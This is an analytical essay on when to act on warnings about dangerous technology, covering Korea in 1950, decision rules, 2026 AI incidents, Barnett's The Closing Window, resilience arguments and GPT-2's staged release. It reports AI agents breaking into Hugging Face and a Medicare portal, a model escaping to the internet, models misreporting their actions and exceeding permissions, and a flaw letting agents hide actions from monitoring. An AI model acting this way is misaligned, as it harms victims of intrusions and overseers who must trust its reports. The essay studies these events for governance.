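George and Holl stress that believing the reports of a coming invasion would have required American officials to reconsider their policy on South Korea, which few of them wanted to do. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from the country in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left it outside the line that American forces would defend in Asia.

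President Truman reversed it anyway on 30 June, when he committed ground troops. By the earlier test of what counts as possible, his government could have promised to defend South Korea before the attack, since it accepted a far greater sacrifice a few days later. But the invasion had also changed what Congress and the public would support, which weakens this evidence. The claim that a clear American commitment might have prevented the war still holds up fairly well, because Soviet records suggest that Stalin approved the attack partly because he expected the United States to stay out.

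In The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer describes a more recent gap between warning and action. American agencies correctly predicted Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine and published much of what they knew, but governments imposed their heaviest sanctions and greatly increased arms deliveries only after the invasion. The officer was by then leading a company's intelligence team, which made the same prediction, and the company moved people to safety in time.

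This comparison relies on the officer's own account, but it fits the argument about the burden of acting. A company can move its staff without asking anyone and bring them back if nothing happens, while sanctions hurt the countries that impose them and need allies to agree. The officer adds that a leader who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible personal consequences, whereas blame for ignoring a correct one is spread across the institution. There is also often no office responsible for turning a warning into a decision.

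### Preparing responses in advance

Officials who wait for an unambiguous warning may get it too late to use. George and Holl therefore recommend preparing a range of responses, so that officials can answer a weak warning with a small, reversible step and a stronger warning with a larger one. In Korea, American officials could have started with more reconnaissance and a private message to Moscow, and held back a public commitment until the evidence was stronger.

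A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so only about 16% of the models it flags are dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Closer monitoring imposes a loss of 1 unit and prevents 10 units of that harm, while a long halt imposes a loss of 30 and prevents 90.

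- After one alarm, monitoring saves about 1.6 units on average, which is more than it costs. A halt saves about 14, which is less than it costs.
- If a second, independent test of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 62%. A halt now saves about 56 units and is worth its cost.

An official who considered only the halt would rightly decide against it after the first alarm, but would be wrong to do nothing. Real tests are rarely independent, though. If the same team builds two tests with the same tools, both will tend to be wrong in the same cases, so the second alarm adds less evidence than it does in this example.

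The people who give warnings also influence whether others act on them. The political scientist Christoph Meyer argues in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) that experts share some of the blame for slow responses, including the response to COVID-19. He wants them to learn how policymakers work, and to state both the consequences they expect and a recommendation that someone can carry out. By that standard, "This model can break into hospital networks, so keep it off the public service until the following flaws are fixed" is a better warning than "This model is dangerous."

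### From a test result to outside notice

A warning about an AI model usually begins with an evaluation inside the company that developed it. The company compares the result with a threshold, its leaders decide what to do, and they may or may not tell anyone outside. A warning can fail at any of these steps.

Evaluation fails if the tests are too easy for the best models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so a developer that promised to stop at a horizon of 40 hours could not use this test to tell whether its model had reached that limit.

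Thresholds determine which results count as warnings. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company must also add safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that the tougher safeguards against cyber attacks apply to a model that can, with little or no human help, find and exploit new flaws and plan and carry out novel attacks.

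The Critical threshold did not stop the break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in September, and it says that model, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the break-in. The agents were therefore running on models that OpenAI had not classed as Critical. They were also being tested and were not on public sale. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as believing, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but applied them only at release, too late to prevent the break-in.

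The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing unusually well, including facts against its own interest. But it points out that OpenAI defines the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and does the assessing itself. Outsiders therefore have trouble comparing this threshold with another developer's levels.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. This makes it clear who must decide, which is more than many organisations do. But the people who judge a warning all work for or govern the company that would bear the cost of a delay, so they have a stake in the decision.

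The last step is telling outsiders. OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Part of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed, because it began a broad review of its models' activity only after the Hugging Face break-in. The date OpenAI discovered the access matters because slow detection would call for better monitoring, while slow disclosure would call for a legal deadline.

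Detection was also slow in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI took several days to realise its agents were responsible, according to *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) by Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025.

### Decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Before any of these incidents, Anthropic changed how it would respond to future warnings. In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and it will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

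Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic already allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. He approves of making promises conditional and public, but observes that this condition only loosens the commitment.

Anthropic faces the race that the signatories of the 2023 pause letter described, in which no company wants to stop alone. A conditional promise could help end that race if each developer promised to pause when the others did. Anthropic's revision relieves Anthropic of a burden without getting anything from a competitor in return.

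OpenAI made its main decisions after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level as reasons for working more urgently on safeguards. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments.

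OpenAI warned publicly about Astra on 7 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Because of the threshold, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, monitored it more closely, and limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group. The threshold may have delayed the release by some weeks, but it mostly affected the terms of release.

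Users bore much of the burden of these restrictions. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber functions would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, told reporters that the extra measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". That is a real loss while AI-assisted attacks are increasing, and the users affected had no part in the decision.

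On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. At the end of the month it also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety and alignment tests (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, Astra misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor did and exceeded its permissions.

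| Decision | Date of warning | Date of action | Who bore the cost | Had harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | No specific warning | 24 February | Nobody at once; possibly the public later | No |
| OpenAI tells Australia about the Medicare portal | 18 June, when the access occurred | 10 September | Australian officials, who lost up to 12 weeks in which to respond | Yes, an intrusion |
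| OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face break-in | Mid-July | Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Yes, an intrusion |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber functions | 7 August | 1–3 September | Mainly users doing legitimate security work | Not from Astra |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September | 20 September | OpenAI | A breach, which OpenAI contained |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, by late September | Late September | OpenAI and waiting customers | None known from this model |

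OpenAI acted on Astra and GPT-6.1 before either model was known to have harmed anyone outside the company. These decisions are weak evidence that test results can prompt a developer to act without an accident, because both came within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, when journalists and officials were watching OpenAI closely. The break-in may have made OpenAI's managers more receptive to the results, just as the invasion of South Korea changed minds in Washington.

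An earlier decision helps distinguish the two explanations. In an August post about Astra, OpenAI recalled that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. No comparable break-in had occurred by then, so a threshold can lead to action by itself. But those measures still allowed OpenAI to release its models. It did not accept a pause in training or the loss of a planned release until after July 2026, and there is only weak evidence that a threshold alone would have led to either.

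How much each company had to give up fits the pattern at least as well. Each OpenAI decision in the table set the company back days or weeks, and OpenAI could carry out each one without a rival's consent. It also kept much of its investment in GPT-6.1. InfoCity reports that the company planned to use the underlying model for more training and for new models in the GPT-6 series. The pledge that Anthropic dropped was open-ended, and keeping it might have meant losing the lead altogether.

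The Medicare notification took the longest. Telling a foreign government about an intrusion is embarrassing and may cause legal trouble, and OpenAI could expect that few outsiders knew about the intrusion until it told them. George and Holl's account predicts a long delay in such a case, but slow detection would produce the same delay.

### October and November 2026

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. They found previously unknown flaws through which an agent could leave its restricted environment and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and cut off internet access for the models in training.

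The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February without knowing it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version, so users remained exposed. They released one after OpenAI told them about the risk.

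These findings are decent evidence that the pause was worthwhile. In 11 days OpenAI discovered weaknesses that it had apparently missed while training continued, which also implies that its earlier confidence in its defences was misplaced. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

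By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The problem had come to public attention only in July, when researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot and thought that officials and the public might be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". The number of organisations notified by October supports that suspicion.

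OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the competition behind the release, which came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, places the new model at the Critical level for cyber attacks. It is also the first model that OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning help with building better AI.

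OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. According to the same passages, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most other alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI still released it. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1, which would make the two decisions consistent. But outsiders can't tell without knowing what result would have stopped the release, which OpenAI could have announced before the tests.

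The day after the release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections at each stage from research to release and covers how it responds to incidents and discloses them. Including the earlier stages was sensible, because OpenAI had learned in July that safeguards at release were not enough. How quickly the company informs the next victim of an incident will be a better test than the document.

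### Shared response plans

Developers have put most of their effort into preventing failures, and Mengesha argues that they have neglected joint planning for how to respond when prevention fails. Each company's policy covers only its own models, usually one type of danger at a time. A model that escapes its developer's control but does nothing further might not fit any of these types, and the people who would have to respond might never have spoken to each other before.

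He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of power grids and similar systems would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans. It might find, for instance, that a developer and a cloud provider each expected the other to shut down a rogue agent.

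This applies George and Holl's idea of prepared responses to several organisations at once, and it has precedents. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents. Mengesha concedes that AI incidents are harder to classify than outbreaks or reactor accidents, and that health and nuclear officials had decades of practice to build trust.

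Some of Mengesha's evidence comes from experiments in which people contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When nobody knows how much is needed, they stop contributing enough, even if they would all rather cooperate. He explains that each person becomes less sure that the others will contribute. AI developers similarly do not know how much capability is dangerous. A registry would tell them only what other developers intend to do. They would still disagree about how much capability is too much, so some of the reluctance seen in the experiments would probably remain.

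Companies also have reasons not to participate. A company that reveals its plans has less room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and it pays for precautions that benefit everyone. Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

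The bond seems essential. Mengesha describes developers' policies as containing firm commitments to halt or withhold a model without the required safeguards, but Anthropic had already weakened its own by the time his paper appeared. A dated public record would have made that change easy to see but not expensive. The registry would probably help more with notifying victims. If OpenAI had filed a promise to inform any victim within a few days of discovering an intrusion, Australian officials could have held it to a definite commitment.

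### A weekly government council

Easterly's article in the Oman Observer proposes a standing council in Washington. Every week, technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask which plausible explanation of the evidence was most dangerous and what to do if it were true. They would send a classified assessment to one White House official, who could order more government testing, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

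Making a single official responsible is the best part of the plan, because it addresses the intelligence officer's complaint in The Cipher Brief that no one was. The officer also recommends regular rehearsals, and leaders who defend subordinates for acting prudently on a sound warning that turns out to be mistaken. A council that met every week would at least get regular practice, and Easterly thinks it would need no new agency or law.

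Her evidence that it would work is weaker. She cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which her agency ran, as proof that fierce competitors will share security information when the government brings them together. She calls it imperfect and says it lacked a regular schedule and the power to bring about decisions. Companies shared information there about outside attackers, which did them little harm. On an AI council, they would be reporting their own failures to the government and their rivals. Some might keep quiet about an incident like the Medicare access unless the law required them to report it.

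Easterly also argues from disasters that followed warnings, including the attacks of September 2001, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. She accepts that not every warning deserves drastic action. But her list includes only disasters, so it cannot show how often such a council would be wrong.

### The cost of more warnings

Both proposals would produce more warnings, and some of these would be false. Suppose a council has a 5% chance each week of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and on average there would be two or three. Running more tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer runs five independent tests and each wrongly flags 10% of safe models, about 41% of safe models will be flagged at least once.

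People who hear too many false alarms stop listening or switch the alarm off. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in 2010. Its general alarm was off so that false alarms would not wake people at three in the morning, and this may have added to the deaths.

In a laboratory experiment, Ugarov and colleagues measured what people would pay for warnings of a bad event whose probability they knew. The participants paid less for less accurate warnings, but the difference was smaller than theory predicts. When the event was unlikely, they did not fully allow for the cost of false alarms. When it was likely, they did not fully allow for the cost of missed events. A catastrophe caused by AI is presumably unlikely in any given month, so officials who reason like the participants may approve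 an alarm system and then be surprised by how often it gives false alarms. Officials would have more at stake than the participants, though, and might think harder.

A correct warning can also lead to an excessive response. In 2009 the World Health Organization rightly predicted that swine flu would spread widely, but it was slow to make clear that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, sees a similar risk after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American officials in 2026, some of whom quickly proposed very strict licensing of new models.

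Graded responses reduce this problem, since a false alarm that leads only to closer monitoring does little damage. They work less well when useful steps take a long time or the harm cannot be undone. According to Lawfare, a few weeks' notice of Mythos might have been enough for people defending computer systems, but vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take much longer to prepare, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Officials would therefore have to accept more false alarms about biological weapons and published weights than about a cyber capability that a developer can still switch off.

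## When is intervention too early, and when is it too late?

Officials who wait for better evidence of a danger may have few options left when it arrives. David Collingridge, a British scholar, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change at first, when nobody can tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that it is very hard to control. According to Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control".

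Governments began cleaning up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why intervention often comes after a technology has spread. The benefits of an innovation usually come quickly and go to particular people, who then defend it, while the harms tend to come later and be spread across society.

The article also finds that industrial democracies have controlled many risks well over the past forty years. They did best when they already understood how the harm occurs. For example, regulators know what factory smoke does to people's lungs, even when the factory uses an unfamiliar process. Nuclear power and civil aviation have good safety records partly because engineers could build in several layers of protection. Risks that arise from research itself have also been easier to manage, which fits the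 experience with recombinant DNA.

Broad, loosely defined capabilities, such as those of general-purpose AI, are among the hardest risks to manage. A single AI capability may be easier. For example, security engineers know what attackers do with software flaws, so they can judge a model that finds flaws much better than they can judge "powerful AI". This is a reason to aim early measures at specific capabilities. Intervening late, as governments did with cars, works only if the damage does not suddenly become irreversible.

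### A rule for acting now or waiting

A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. It uses five quantities:

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- L is the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts.
- C is the cost of acting.
- e₀ is the share of the loss that acting now would remove.
- e₁ is the share that acting later would remove.

Someone who acts now pays C whether or not the danger is real, and still faces an expected loss of pL(1 − e₀). Someone who waits pays C only if the danger proves real, which comes to pC on average, and faces an expected loss of pL(1 − e₁). Acting now is better when

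C(1 − p) < pL(e₀ − e₁).

The left side is the average amount spent on dangers that turn out not to exist, and the right side is the extra harm that early action prevents. The table uses invented numbers, with p = 0.1, L = 1000, C = 20 and e₀ = 0.8.

| Share removed by acting later (e₁) | C(1 − p) | pL(e₀ − e₁) | Total expected cost of acting now | Total expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
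| 0.3 | 18 | 50 | 40 | 72 | Act now |
| 0.7 | 18 | 10 | 40 | 32 | Wait |

The danger is equally likely and serious in both rows, but the better choice changes because late action is much more effective in the second. The two choices are equally good when e₁ is 0.62.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that the case for strong action can weaken over time, even as evidence improves. Closing borders does the most good at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease. By the time the disease has spread everywhere, they know much more, but closing borders achieves little.

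The rule assumes that acting costs the same at both dates. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes Collingridge's expectation that late control would be "costly and slow". If acting later costs 150 instead of 20, the left side becomes 20 − 0.1 × 150, or 5, and acting now is better even when e₁ is 0.7. The rule also assumes that anyone who waits will learn whether the danger is real before it is too late to act.

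People also disagree about the cost of acting. Governments often fear that safety rules will make them lose their lead over a rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that such leads are short, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. If leads are short, C is smaller, but e₀ can be smaller too, because a country that restrains only its own companies will not keep a capability out of the world for long when rivals catch up within months.

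The probability p is the hardest number to estimate. With the invented figures, acting now is better if p is above about 4% when e₁ is 0.3, or above about 17% when e₁ is 0.7. Forecasters' estimates of AI risks can differ by far more than the gap between these thresholds. The rule can't settle such disagreements, but officials can use it to check whether they affect the decision. For example, two officials who put p at 20% and 60% would both act now in either row of the table.

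### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide they need to. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours restraint and published Grace's study of Szilard. He also helped write the proposed international agreement on which he bases his analysis.

Under that agreement, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they would do five things:

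- move all AI chips, except those in small clusters, into monitored data centres
- install monitoring that detects forbidden training and resists tampering
- track newly made chips so that they go only to those data centres
- restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less compute
- check that other governments were doing the same.

People could keep using existing AI systems, which Barnett assumes are not catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

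The agreement concentrates on training because training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

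Barnett lists 15 pathways, in four groups, by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily each could be undone.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Someone defeats the chip monitoring | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new production | – |
| Limits on training | – | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
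| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone trains one; its weights get out; a model that can copy itself and run without people gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody will enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states, or war breaks out | – |

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. It would fall 100-fold in about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 1.1 years at the faster rate. A training run that now needs 10,000 chips would then need only 100 of the same chips for the same length of time. Governments would have to find and monitor much smaller clusters, or stop the research that improves the algorithms.

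Barnett is right that this is almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a method. But how urgently governments need to act depends heavily on which estimate is right. They could perhaps negotiate an inspection system in four years, but almost certainly not in one. The figure of 60 comes from a blog post by MIRI's own technical team, and its title says only that the rate "might actually be" that high.

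The assumption that existing models are safe enough to keep using may already be out of date. Barnett's definition includes models that help substantially to build dangerous ones, and OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model High for AI self-improvement, though that rating does not prove that the model meets the definition. If an existing model meets it, a limit on training alone would come too late, and governments would also have to monitor how people use much smaller clusters.

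His political ratings seem somewhat optimistic. He counts a government's refusal of inspections as reversible, citing the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive checks on nuclear sites despite distrusting each other. But they agreed to this only after decades of arms racing, and a government that can reverse its refusal may still do so too late.

Barnett also concedes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. The uncertainty is real, but governments cannot work out how early to act from this argument alone, since someone could have made it in any year since AI research began. They also need evidence about how quickly particular options are disappearing,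 such as how many chips have left the large data centres.

His recommendations are more modest than the agreement. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in few places, develop monitoring, measure AI capabilities, and talk to each other. He describes the costs as relatively small but does not estimate them. His description is plausible for mandatory reports to the government. Steering small buyers to rent chips rather than own them would burden them more, because they would depend on a few large companies.

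Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also thinks governments are behind, and wrote in June 2026 that even their recent steps might trail AI's progress by at least a year. His company would have to follow any new rules, but rules that bind every developer could also ease pressure from its competitors.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect training to keep getting cheaper, but they conclude that governments should not rely on keeping powerful AI scarce. They oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build models or banning the publication of weights.

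One practical objection to restricting who can build capable models is that many organisations already know how. As costs fall, a government would have to watch more people to enforce the same restriction. A restriction also concentrates power in a few companies and makes many products depend on the same models, so a flaw in one model could affect all of them. If the weights leak anyway, a society that relied on the restriction will have prepared few other defences.

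Kolt and colleagues also warn that early rules can lock mistaken categories into law. For example, a regulator might label all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk, even though some decide whether a customer gets paid and others only turn scanned letters into text. Kolt and colleagues would reduce this problem with rules that regulators revise as they learn. The European Union's AI Act allows some revision of this kind, but Kolt and colleagues find it unclear what information would lead the EU to add a system to its high-risk list or remove one.

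Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation in the decision rule. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but nobody has comparable records or an exact model for AI catastrophes. They also think that a democratic government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their criticism of the probabilities is sound, but a government still has to choose, and if it waits, it is also relying on a guess about the danger and about how well it could respond later.

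They propose resilience instead, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Against AI-assisted hacking, governments could help hospitals and power companies find and fix their own security flaws. Against biological weapons, they could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences would also help against human attackers, so the money would not be wasted if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

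The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access to a capability delays its spread by a few months at most. It also describes how the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because the software might help criminals. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

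The essay's best precedent is software that automatically searches for flaws in other software. Anyone has been able to download such tools for years, and they work on a scale no human could match. Defenders used them too and could examine their own systems more closely than attackers could, so the tools became an important part of cyber defence. The essay acknowledges that things went less smoothly in the early days of the internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

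Restriction and resilience can therefore work together where defenders need only a few months, as with many software flaws, but less well in biology. Resilience is also politically difficult, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because it needs legislatures, many agencies and private organisations to spend money and cooperate. The American federal government has a poor record of this. A fair comparison would allow for poor funding of resilience as well as poor enforcement of restrictions.

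In 2025, the two authors thought catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster, was the most speculative of the risks they considered. They expected a badly behaved system to fail at unimportant tasks and be redesigned before anyone gave it a consequential one. The Hugging Face break-in partly fits this expectation, but OpenAI improved its safeguards only after agents had done the damage during testing.

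They acknowledge that they could be wrong. Releasing more models openly would make society more resilient if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

The decision rule can include preparation as a third choice. In the row where e₁ is 0.3, waiting has an expected cost of 72 and acting now has one of 40. If spending 3 now on preparation would raise e₁ to 0.7, preparing and then waiting would have an expected cost of 3 + 2 + 30 = 35, lower than either. Barnett's chip tracking and Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger defences could both serve as preparation. Chip tracking is useful mainly if governments later decide to restrain AI, while stronger defences help either way.

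### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried early restraint with GPT-2, a language model that predicted the next word in a text. It had 1.5 billion weights, which was large at the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because it was concerned about malicious uses. It released a much smaller version instead. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

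OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. After releasing a version with 774 million weights in August, OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that misuse of that version, or a partner's findings, might change its plans for the full model. It released the full model about nine months after the first announcement.

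OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* describes what the company and its partners had found by then:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible the model's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for one with 355 million weights. The last step in size had therefore added little.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
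- OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low for the detector to work by itself.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, was among those who called it fearmongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Researchers outside OpenAI could not fully check its results without the model. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but did not say whether it should have withheld GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case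 for releasing the model but did not claim to know the right answer.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published arguments for and against releasing GPT-2. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to release it. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that AI research would be sustainable only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

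Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped make OpenAI's decision about GPT-2. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) concludes that all the misuses he and his colleagues predicted did happen, but mostly years later with much better models, and that they did less damage than OpenAI had feared. The most disruptive use, producing low-quality text to make money online, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark thinks they went wrong partly by imagining what an organisation as skilled as OpenAI could do with GPT-2. Misuse became common only when simple products let ordinary people use such models.

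Withholding GPT-2 therefore looks too early. The full release caused no known disaster, and other developers had already published larger models by then. This makes it unlikely that an immediate release in February would have caused serious harm, though it does not prove that it would have been harmless. In the decision rule, L was small for this model, and there was plenty of time to respond to its successors.

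The delay also did little direct harm, since outsiders waited only nine months for the full model and researchers used the time to produce useful measurements. The damage to OpenAI's credibility was probably greater. Clark admits that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support its warnings. For instance, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had not tested whether GPT-2 could impersonate people. A company that warns the public without such evidence may find it harder to get attention when a later model really is dangerous.

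Clark also suspects that the restriction backfired, because other developers built and released similar models partly to prove OpenAI wrong. That may have been one motive, but GPT-2 was also a valuable result that they had good reason to copy. His evidence about cost is stronger. He roughly estimates that training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later. This 200-fold fall, or about 2.9-fold a year, reflects cheaper computing as well as better algorithms. At that rate, no agreement could have kept GPT-2 scarce for long, although five years is long enough to prepare for a model that is actually dangerous.

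The experience made Clark wary of strict early laws. He argues that governments rarely give back powers they have gained, so a mistaken law may outlast the fear that produced it. He would rather support a few policies that make sense whatever happens. One, proposed in the original GPT-2 announcement, is for governments to systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

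Barnett, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about most restrictions, but they all want developers to tell governments more and to protect employees who report dangers. These measures address the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because officials would learn about harmful capabilities sooner, but they would not by themselves give officials any power to stop those capabilities.

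## What have governments achieved so far by acting early on AI?

California has considered both making developers tell officials about dangerous capabilities and giving officials power to stop them. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The two bills are unusually comparable because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both and much the same companies lobbied over them.

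### SB 1047 and SB 53

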